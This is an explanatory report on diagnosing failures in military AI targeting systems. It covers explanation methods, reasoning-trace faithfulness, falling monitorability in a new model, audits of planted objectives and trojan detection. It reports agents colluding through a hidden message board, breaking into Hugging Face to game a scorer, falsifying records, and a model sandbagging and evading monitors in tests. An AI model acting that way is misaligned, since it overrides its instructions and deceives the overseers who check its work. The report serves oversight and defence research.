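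The Israeli military denied the central claim the same day, saying that it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorist operatives (The Washington Times, 2024). It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a London defense institute, notes that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems.

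If the sample was taken as described, its design had merit because it was random and preceded the system's wider use. If it covered 300 cases and 270 were correct, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 86 to 93 percent, so sampling error alone would not explain a gap between 90 and 70 percent. Common Dreams, drawing on Abraham's article, reports that the system marked 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks. Even at the sampled error rate of 10 percent, about 3,700 of them would have been marked in error, with a range of roughly 2,600 to 5,200.

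That range covers only sampling error, and the checkers may also have been wrong. If they relied on the same records as the system, they would have repeated its mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If the checkers missed a fifth of the errors and wrongly flagged no one, a measured error rate of 10 percent would mean a true rate of 12.5 percent.

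A single percentage also doesn't show how the errors were distributed. Common Dreams quotes an officer from the article as saying that most mistakes came from phones that a suspect had handed to a son, an older brother or a stranger. If that is right, the errors were systematic. If 15 of the 300 people sampled were using a phone that had recently changed hands, the system could have been wrong about all 15 and still have been right about 90 percent of the sample. A phone can also change hands after the check, so a correct entry on the list may lead to the wrong person by the time of the strike.

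The sample tested only affiliation, not whether a strike was lawful or whom else it would kill. It included nobody the system had passed over. It also could not show whether accuracy held up as people later moved and changed phones. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 10 to 13 percent would have taken about 670 further checks, at the usual risks of a false alarm and a missed rise.

If officers knew the system had a 10 percent error rate and approved its use anyway, they had accepted those errors in advance, so errors within that rate do not show that the system's objective had departed from what its commanders wanted.

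## What did DARPA's Explainable AI program show about explanations?

Checking a classifier's labels against outcomes can show that its errors cluster at dusk or lean toward false alarms, but not what in the pictures caused them. Explanation methods are meant to show that. Much of the US military's research on these methods came from the Explainable AI program (XAI) of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon. DARPA formulated the program in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of a toolkit that grew out of the program.

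### Who the explanations were for

Early AI programs could explain a result by listing the logical steps they had followed, but a neural network has no such steps to list. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 progress report, Gunning and Aha write that the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain. They call their graph of this trade-off "notional", meaning that it is based on informed opinion, not measurement. DARPA wanted methods that were easier to explain and still accurate.

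The program aimed the explanations at end users, not engineers, and chose two problem areas. In data analysis, software that sifts video and text gives recommendations to an intelligence analyst, who has to weed out the false alarms. In autonomy, an operator reviews what a drone or robot did on one mission and decides which tasks to give it on the next.

Eleven teams built explanation systems. Five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, which Gunning (2016) had also listed as a research topic in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, his briefing to prospective bidders. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

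### Saliency maps

A saliency map colors each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the output. Some methods calculate the colors from the network's internal numbers. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a method that needs only inputs and outputs, so it would also work on a vendor's sealed model:

1. Generate many random masks, each of which hides part of the picture.
2. Run the classifier on every masked picture and record its score for the label in question.
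3. Give each pixel the average score of the masked pictures in which that pixel stayed visible.

Write $I$ for the picture, $f$ for the classifier's score and $M_i(\lambda)$ for the $i$-th mask at pixel $\lambda$, equal to 1 where the pixel is visible and 0 where it is hidden. With $N$ masks, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ for the chance that a pixel stays visible, the importance of a pixel is approximately

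$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda),$$

where $\odot$ means that the mask multiplies the picture pixel by pixel.

Suppose the drone's classifier labels a pipe truck on a snowy field "launcher", and an analyst divides the picture into just two regions, the vehicle and the snow around it. Covering each region with gray gives these invented scores:

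| Vehicle | Snow | "Launcher" score |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.91 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.88 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.14 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0.05 |

Masking the vehicle barely changes the score, but masking the snow lowers it sharply. If all four combinations are equally likely, the vehicle's importance is the average of 0.91 and 0.14, or about 0.53, and the snow's is the average of 0.91 and 0.88, or about 0.90. The map would therefore show the snow as brighter than the vehicle it surrounds.

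The scores suggest that the classifier treats snow as a sign of launchers, but the analyst should check this before relying on it. The drop to 0.14 could also mean that the classifier uses the snow only to judge how bright the vehicle is. More generally, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticizes widely used explanation tools for blurring correlation and causation, and warns that they can highlight variables with no statistical relation to the outcome. The score of 0.88 with the vehicle hidden counts against the brightness theory, unless a gray patch on snow looks like a launcher to the classifier. This is plausible, since Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region on a plain background can make a classifier answer "balloon". An unedited photograph of an empty snowfield would help settle the matter, because if it scores high for "launcher", neither the gray patch nor the brightness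 of a vehicle can be responsible.

### Words, rules and examples

Several teams worked on explanations written as sentences. One approach trains a second network, similar to one that writes photo captions, on justifications written by people. But the second network can learn what people usually write about launchers without learning what the classifier used. Under the snow picture, it might print "launcher, because of the row of tubes". Raytheon BBN's team tried to tie the words more closely to the classifier by matching individual units inside it to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those units were active, the system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had wheels and handlebars.

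A person can directly follow the steps of an interpretable model. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Texas A&M's team used "mimic learning", in which a simple model learns to imitate a complex one and people then read the simple one. If the simple model matches the complex one in 98 percent of cases, the other 2 percent may still include the cases an investigator cares about.

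Oregon State's team opened up the values on which a game-playing agent based its choices. The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a numerical reward. In any state $s$, it picks the action $a$ with the highest expected future reward $Q(s,a)$. The team trained it to predict each kind of reward separately, so that

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

An attack might have an expected value of +110 for destroying an enemy fort and −40 for damage to friendly forts. A user who sees a separate bar for each value learns more than one who sees only the total of 70.

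Explanations by example show the user a few training pictures that lead to the classifier's answer. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) selects these pictures using a second model that simulates the human learner. If the classifier labels a barn a flagpole, the program searches for two barn pictures and two flagpole pictures that would make the simulated learner give the same answer. These pictures show the user what the classifier's "flagpole" category looks like. The same calculation, applied to pixels instead of whole pictures, produces the same saliency map as RISE.

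A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the system to act differently. Editing the system's input often gives the wrong kind of explanation. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vision system that misses a pedestrian. A person wants to hear that brighter clothing would have helped, but the system's inputs are pixels. The team, at Charles River Analytics, therefore changed features that people can understand in a simulated world, such as the number of enemies in one area, and recorded how the agent's action changed. They used the results to build a separate causal model linking features to actions, which they could query for changes that would reverse a decision.

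Usually many different changes would have altered the outcome. Druce and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle from philosophy, in which some flowers die after both the gardener and the Queen of England fail to water them. Either could have saved the flowers, but only the gardener's failure seems to explain their death. No general method exists for making a computer rank the possible changes as a person would.

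Other teams tried to summarize an agent's whole policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Carnegie Mellon's team generated plain-language descriptions from logs of an agent's behavior and flagged outliers. The Palo Alto Research Center divided a simulated drone's flight path into segments that its software could explain one by one. A summary can also pick out the moments when the agent's choice mattered most, measured by the difference in expected reward between its best and worst actions. Those moments would be a sensible starting point for an investigator with thousands of logged decisions.

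### What users gained

Under the evaluation plan, evaluators would compare people who received full explanations with people who received partial explanations, no explanations, or an ordinary system that could not produce them. They would measure satisfaction, understanding, task performance and appropriate trust, which means knowing when to rely on a system and when not to.

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's 2021 DARPA briefing, reports about 12,700 participants across the program's user studies, 10,800 of whom worked unsupervised. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need help, and they were more useful when the AI was wrong. The mental effort of reading them could also lower performance.

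The preference is the least informative of these results. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) notes that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex causal systems, so a satisfied user may understand very little. Asking users to predict what the system will do is a better test of understanding.

Yang and colleagues ran that test by showing participants a picture and two possible labels and asking them to guess which label an image classifier had chosen. A group of 76 received no explanation, and a group of 66 received both example pictures and saliency maps. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the pictures, far more often than in normal use. The last row of the table shows the results recalculated for a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time, assuming people would predict its right and wrong answers as well as they did in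 the experiment.

| Share of the classifier's answers that people predicted | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All pictures in the experiment | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| All pictures, if the classifier were right 95% of the time | 82.6% | 77.2% |

People without explanations mostly assumed that the classifier's answers would match their own. Explanations weakened that assumption and helped people anticipate more of the classifier's mistakes. But people also expected mistakes where there were none, so if the classifier had been 95 percent accurate, explanations would have made their predictions worse overall. Explanations would have improved predictions overall only if the classifier's accuracy had been below about 64 percent.

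Signal detection theory can separate better judgment from greater suspicion. Its index $d'$ measures how well people distinguish the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, whatever their general level of suspicion. Calculated from the group averages, $d'$ rises only from 0.60 to 0.65, so most of the change probably came from greater suspicion. Greater suspicion can still help an officer about to approve a strike, but it falls far short of understanding the classifier.

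*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested the Oregon State agent on 124 people without AI training. Each person watched it make 14 decisions about which object to attack in a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw the reward bars, a third saw both, and a fourth neither. Afterward, participants described in their own words how the agent made its decisions. The group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005).

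The accuracy of participants' predictions of the agent's next move varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over time. When the agent's choice was counterintuitive, no group did better than random guessing among four targets. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with none predicted best. Anderson and colleagues think the extra information overwhelmed the people with both explanations, who ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

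*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 280 online workers predicted how a model would answer questions about pictures. DARPA partly funded the work, and most of the researchers came from Georgia Tech, a partner in Raytheon BBN's team. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 50 practice pictures and then 50 test pictures. After each practice guess, some workers saw the model's actual answer. These workers predicted the model's exact answers 51 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for workers without feedback. When workers predicted whether the model would be right, feedback raised their accuracy from 63 to about 76 percent.

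Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed people the model's confidence scores and two kinds of map marking the parts of the picture it relied on. These explanations made no significant difference, whether people saw them with feedback, without feedback, or only during practice. The model's answers followed strong patterns, such as "no" to the rain question whatever the picture showed, and people discovered these patterns from 50 recorded answers. This is a reason for military investigators to look at a run of logged outputs before studying the explanation of any one of them.

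The study by Druce and colleagues comes closest to a diagnosis. They built a fault into an agent that helped people play a small version of the strategy game StarCraft II. In certain situations the agent stopped shooting and walked toward the enemy, for example when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of friendly marines was odd. Participants played first alone, then with the agent, and finally with the agent after studying counterfactual explanations of its recorded actions. Their performance and understanding both improved after the explanations, and many learned to lure enemies out of the corner where the agent failed.

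So explanations can help people find a systematic deviation with a definite trigger, but the evidence has limits. Druce and colleagues leave the detailed findings to another publication and give neither the number of participants nor the size of the improvement. The explanations also came last, so practice may account for part of the gain, although Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanation. The causal model used features such as health, position and numbers of units, and the planted faults were built from the same features. In a real failure, the trigger may not be among the features the software can name.

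### Where explanations failed or misled

Some AI systems behave in ways that have no sensible explanation. Before the StarCraft study, the Charles River team trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar, and it regularly finished most or all of the first level. It seemed to dodge enemies skillfully. But its reactions to counterfactual changes made no sense, and the team at first suspected a bug in the explanation software. Then they removed the enemies, which should have made the game easier, and the agent's score collapsed. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for avoiding enemies. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so and can't say what he would do in a different play. The failure to find consistent counterfactuals was useful evidence because it exposed a brittle agent that had passed normal testing.

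Correct explanations can also fail because users reject them. In the StarCraft work, some participants understood an explanation but dismissed it because no human player would fail that way. Many described the agent as if it were human, saying, for example, that it was scared of the big enemies. Some read goals, beliefs and tactics into behavior as simple as attacking the nearest enemy. Officers reviewing a strike could easily do the same with a targeting program.

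There is less evidence on unwarranted trust. Turek reports that users trusted a self-driving system significantly more when they could give it advice than when it only offered explanations. Greater trust is an improvement only if it tracks accuracy. Suppose explanations raise the share of correct "launcher" labels that officers accept from 80 to 90 percent, and the share of wrong ones from 40 to 60 percent. Average trust would rise, but officers would approve 50 percent more wrong strikes.

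Presentation alone can change how readily people accept advice. In a controlled study published by the National Intelligence University (2023), self-rated nonexperts were significantly more likely to accept an AI agent's recommendations when the format changed each time. A new format is no reason to believe a recommendation, so some of that acceptance was probably unwarranted. Experienced professionals were more accurate with the more explainable recommendations but engaged reluctantly with sophisticated algorithms. Specialists can also be misled. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried their own task, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

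### What came after the program

Kitware, a software company that took part in XAI, says it built the first version of the open-source Explainable AI Toolkit during a one-year follow-on project. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues) describes the toolkit's saliency component. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* lists the toolkit among the company's contributions to JATIC, the Pentagon suite of test software that also includes DataEval. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a further $2.2 million JATIC contract to continue work on the toolkit and on a companion toolkit for testing robustness.

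A tutorial from NRTK, the companion toolkit, combines the two. A tester degrades pictures in controlled steps and draws a new saliency map at each step. If accuracy falls as the bright area of the map moves from the vehicle to the background, the tester has a clue to why the model fails as well as a measure of how badly. These descriptions come from the tools' vendor, so they show that the tools exist but not how well they work on military systems.

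In February 2026, DARPA invited proposals for CLARA, a program that combines machine learning with automated reasoning (DARPA, 2026). The reasoning part would produce proofs with "strong logical explainability". Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, classes CLARA as exploratory basic research. Possible uses include command and control and "kill webs", networks that link sensors to weapons. CLARA continues XAI's interest in interpretable models more than its work on saliency maps. With proposals due in April 2026, it is too early to expect results. Another DARPA program, AIQ, seeks mathematical guarantees of when AI systems can be trusted, according to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*.

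### From one decision to a shared cause

Most of XAI's user tests measured whether one person understood a system well enough to predict or use its outputs. Someone diagnosing a targeting system has to find out whether many errors share a cause, and good explanations of single decisions may not reveal that. For example, the target-ranking program discussed earlier, which overrates whatever officers approve quickly, might cite heavy traffic at the site to explain one proposal and radio signals to explain another. An officer could find both explanations reasonable and correctly predict the program's next choice. The bias toward quickly approved targets would show only when someone compared hundreds of proposals with what the sites turned out to be.

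Explanations are more useful for finding shortcuts, which are features that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of sheep in which a classifier also detected a cow. The saliency map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, which led them to suspect that the training pictures contained few black sheep. In the Oregon State study, eight people noticed that the agent predicted penalties for hitting friendly forts even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned this during training, when it sometimes attacked at random. Only about one in eight of the people who saw the reward bars noticed the fault, if the groups were roughly equal in size, but nobody without the bars did.

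Carnegie Mellon's team built a tool to help people detect deliberately poisoned classifiers. It generates altered pictures that give clues to what the hidden trigger looks like, and the user then tests candidate triggers to confirm the poisoning. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person using this tool performed better than automated detectors alone. The team also found that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so an enemy who did not poison the classifier could still exploit it.

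The snow picture needs a similar procedure. Suppose the drone's unit has confirmed 20 false "launcher" labels in snowy places. In 16 of them, the score drops sharply when an analyst masks the snow but hardly changes when the analyst masks the vehicle. The analyst then repeats the test on 20 real launchers on snow that the same version labeled correctly before fielding. If 15 of those labels also depend on the snow, the classifier often relied on snow even when it was correct, and it had this fault before the drone was fielded.

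The developers can then look for the source of the dependence in the training pictures. If 96 percent of the launchers stand on snow, compared with 10 percent of the other vehicles, that imbalance probably caused the shortcut, and the developers can collect more pictures of launchers off snow and other vehicles on it. Counting snowy pictures requires no explanation method, but the developers might never have thought to do it without the saliency map.

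## Can explanations, reasoning traces or model internals show what a system was pursuing?

A saliency map that highlights snow is a useful lead only if the classifier relied on the snow. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the output. People can't judge faithfulness by whether an explanation makes sense to them, because a sensible explanation may have little to do with the system. They have to test it by changing the system or its input and checking whether the explanation changes as it should.

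### Saliency maps from a scrambled network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) sets out the best-known test of this kind. Everything a network has learned is in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If a saliency map stays the same when those numbers change, it can't show what the network learned. One common explanation is the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each input. In the simplest case, a model with two inputs, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so changing the weights always changes the explanation.

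For a full-size network, the test has four steps:

1. Draw a saliency map of a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the network's parameters with random numbers, either all at once, cumulatively from the last layer back to the first, or in one layer at a time.
3. Draw the map of the same picture again.
4. Measure how similar the two maps are, for example by rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

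A second test retrains the network on the same pictures with shuffled labels, so it can't learn any real connection between a picture and its category. The map should change again.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced attribution maps that did not depend on the model's parameters or training data. Such a map can resemble the output of an edge detector, so an analyst might see the outline of a truck and conclude that the classifier had relied on the right part of the image, even if its parameters had been scrambled and it could no longer recognize trucks.

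Later work narrowed the problem and raised doubts about the test. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to scrambling. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the pictures. On composite pictures in which only one of several objects determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to programs that locate and label several objects in one picture, which is closer to what targeting software does.

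*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied this test to a newer type of image network. The network's maps changed greatly when its parameters were scrambled, and the paper took this as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the model's parameters and still highlight the wrong region. RISE, the masking method, would almost certainly pass the test because it builds its maps from the classifier's own scores, yet a gray patch can still make those maps misleading.

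Even a perfectly faithful saliency map shows only which parts of an image influenced the classifier's output. It would highlight the snow just as strongly if an enemy had tampered with the training images as if the developers had happened to photograph most launchers in winter.

### What a reasoning trace leaves out

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, that a language model writes before it answers may not show what the model was trying to do. The mechanisms that produce an answer are hard to observe, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) points out, so researchers usually test whether a trace is faithful to them by looking for contradictions in the model's behavior.

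In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models could base an answer on a superficial cue in the prompt and then write a justification that didn't mention it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes this work alongside experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut reasoning traces short or inserted errors into them and found that models could often still reach the right answer. If a model gives the same answer without the reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

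The hint test developed from this work. Researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that one such comparison found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason at length. That comparison used only one kind of hint, which tests whether a model defers to the user's opinion.

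Testers could run a hint test on the assistant that mistook a clinic for a weapons depot. In an invented example, they ask 200 questions about sites, with and without a planted message from an informant. With the message, 60 answers switch to the one it suggests. When the testers repeat the questions without the message, 10 answers switch the same way by chance, so the message caused about 50 of the switches. If the traces for 20 of those 50 switches cite the message, the model discloses the influence 40 percent of the time.

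Suppose the model also cites 5 percent of messages that had no influence. A citation then multiplies the odds that the message mattered by $0.40/0.05=8$, while the absence of a citation multiplies them by only $0.60/0.95\approx0.63$. Under these assumptions, a trace is much better at identifying a cause than at ruling one out.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for contradictions between models' answers, without using planted hints. A model might answer yes both when asked whether site A is larger than site B and when asked whether B is larger than A, with a plausible argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

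A monitor may not need a completely faithful trace. A 2025 METR post, listed in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), argues in its title that a trace "may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'". For example, a trace that misdescribes the arithmetic behind a target's priority could still contain a plan to hide that target from the officer. *Lie to Me* distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, and reports that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its traces omit key factors.

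### Falling monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

In mid-2025, researchers from several laboratories argued that monitoring chains of thought was valuable but "fragile". Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a coauthor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 alongside GPT-6 Astra, reports that the new model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

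OpenAI tested Astra both with its signals left alone and with an incentive to evade monitoring, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. In the standard evaluations, Astra's traces contained less incriminating information about its misbehavior. The decrease was "substantial" and appeared at most output lengths, according to the card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

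Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning trace contains. The trade publication Forkast reports scores of 60.9 percent for Astra and 16.1 percent for Sol. OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. Comparing the models by their flags requires knowing the monitor's detection rate for each. If the monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's serious misbehavior but only 45 percent of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two models misbehaved equally often. Nothing published shows that this happened, and a monitor can have access to a model's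 actions as well as its reasoning.

OpenAI's Astra model uses a looped architecture, which passes its internal numbers repeatedly through the same layers. Several safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. A military that relied on reasoning traces to review its targeting assistant could lose that evidence when it upgraded to a new model. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought.

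### Motives in the Hugging Face records

The best public example of inferring an AI system's motives from its records comes from a cybersecurity test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a benchmark called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish why for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

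About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues concluded from the messages and traces that the agents broke into the site mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. A list of the agents' actions alone would have suggested that they were stealing answers, because the site might have held solutions to their test. Many agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the prescribed way, and the group had already found another way to produce the answers. However, the agents mistakenly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the prescribed method,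 a check that OpenAI had never implemented.

To measure the motives, the investigators had AI analysts tag the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

| Motive detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, its source code or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records in private datasets | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
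| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The motive tags total 367, or nearly four per agent, and at least 86 agents must have been tagged with both of the first two motives. When the AI analysts had to choose a primary motive, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60 percent of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues write that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they did not check the classifications in detail. The finding that nearly all the agents were interested in the scorer is therefore more reliable than the 60 percent figure.

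Some of the agents' actions support what they wrote. Agents that reasoned about helping the group also ran experiments that could have ruined their own scores. Many agents wanted to deceive a reader of their transcripts, but they showed no interest in altering their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. A reasoning trace is better evidence when the agent does not expect it to be read by whoever it wants to deceive.

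The traces also make it unlikely that an ambiguous instruction caused the attack, unlike in the shutdown experiments. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often stated that their behavior was unintended, and the investigators found none that concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them sent an alert.

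### How far the investigators trusted their conclusions

Wijk and colleagues were less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand. The transcripts were too long to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to review them. About 5 percent of the attacking agents also ran on this model. The reviewing model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

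In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but successful tampering would be harder to notice. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from the published report, and it allowed no more than 30 quotations of raw reasoning. Wijk and colleagues write that, apart from the removals they disclose, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

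The choice of records mattered even more. During their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check suggested that these covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. The investigators learned that agents had successfully falsified records only on the third visit, with about 1,000 more transcripts. A military investigator who receives only the logs from around the time of a strike could miss conduct that began days earlier.

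The investigators could not use replay either, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. With a working copy, they could have tested the proposed motive directly by telling new agents that the scorer did not read transcripts and seeing whether they still attacked.

Finally, the inquiry did not cover how training produced the behavior. The agents pursued a passing score in ways their instructions prohibited, so their effective objective differed from the intended one. Training may have rewarded only the score, or the model may have learned the behavior despite a sound reward. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

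### Audits of planted objectives

Nobody knows for certain what the Hugging Face agents were pursuing, so we can't check whether the inquiry reached the right answer. Researchers avoid this problem by training models to have an objective that they know but the auditors don't, then testing whether the auditors can find it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 concerning behaviors, such as deferring to users or secret loyalty to a country, and does not admit to it when asked directly. An AI investigator then audited the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools provoked the behavior with a wide variety of prompts generated by other models. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The investigator found behaviors learned from synthetic documents more easily than those learned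 from demonstrations, and extra training against confessing made the audits harder.

Auditors' success rate at finding planted behaviors may therefore not apply to an objective a model acquired by accident. Suppose auditors believe there is a 10 percent chance that a targeting assistant has a hidden objective, and that their tools would find it 60 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a hidden objective falls to $0.04/0.94$, or about 4 percent. If the tools would find an accidental objective only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 8 percent.

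Auditors with access to a model's internal numbers can look for an objective more directly. Many methods use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those numbers down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. People then try to infer what each feature stands for from the text that activates it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives in each of two models, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The method set aside what the model shared with a panel of reference models and examined the rest. The text that most strongly activated the resulting features explicitly named the objective, and the features were on average 5 to 22 times more active in transcripts that showed the objective than in control transcripts.

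That result is strong, but an investigator would usually face a harder problem. The method ranked features by comparing transcripts that showed the objective with transcripts that did not, so someone had to know which were which. The planted objectives were also deliberately absent from the reference models. If several military models had learned the same wrong objective from shared training data, comparing them could exclude the feature the auditors needed to find.

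### TrojAI and planted triggers

A related problem is detecting trojans, which are planted behaviors that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as the painted stripe that makes a poisoned classifier output "launcher". The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, worked on this problem for several years through its TrojAI program, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to detect trojans in a finished model.

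Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. Analysts usually train a detector on many clean and poisoned models of the same type, but getting enough of them is difficult. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a round of the program with 210 training models spread over nine combinations of task and architecture, or about 23 for each. Even after the researchers added more models, their detectors averaged an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

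Trigger inversion works backward from the suspicious output. In a typical version, a computer takes ordinary pictures $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and searches for a small patch $\delta$ that makes the classifier $f$ give the label $t$ to all of them:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i\oplus\delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\|\delta\|.$$

Here $\oplus$ means pasting the patch into the picture, $L$ is a penalty for any label other than $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large patches. If a tiny patch makes the model label every vehicle a launcher, someone may have planted that trigger. Reese and colleagues say this approach is arguably the program's most successful, especially for larger models, but it takes much more computing.

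A recovered trigger is of little use to a soldier who can't recognize it. In a 2024 competition, the second-best entry, from a TrojAI team, recovered triggers from a poisoned image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify them from eight options. On average, 59 percent recognized the small stickers and 63 percent the everyday objects, such as a fork. For textures spread over the whole picture, such as wood grain, the average was 12.5 percent, the same as guessing.

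The program's most important finding for diagnosis is that clean models can contain "natural trojans", shortcuts that an enemy can exploit just as if someone had planted them. The drone classifier's reliance on earthworks is an example. A trojan detector might flag it, but developers could not tell from the alarm whether an enemy in their supply chain had planted the shortcut or the model had learned it from an unbalanced set of pictures.

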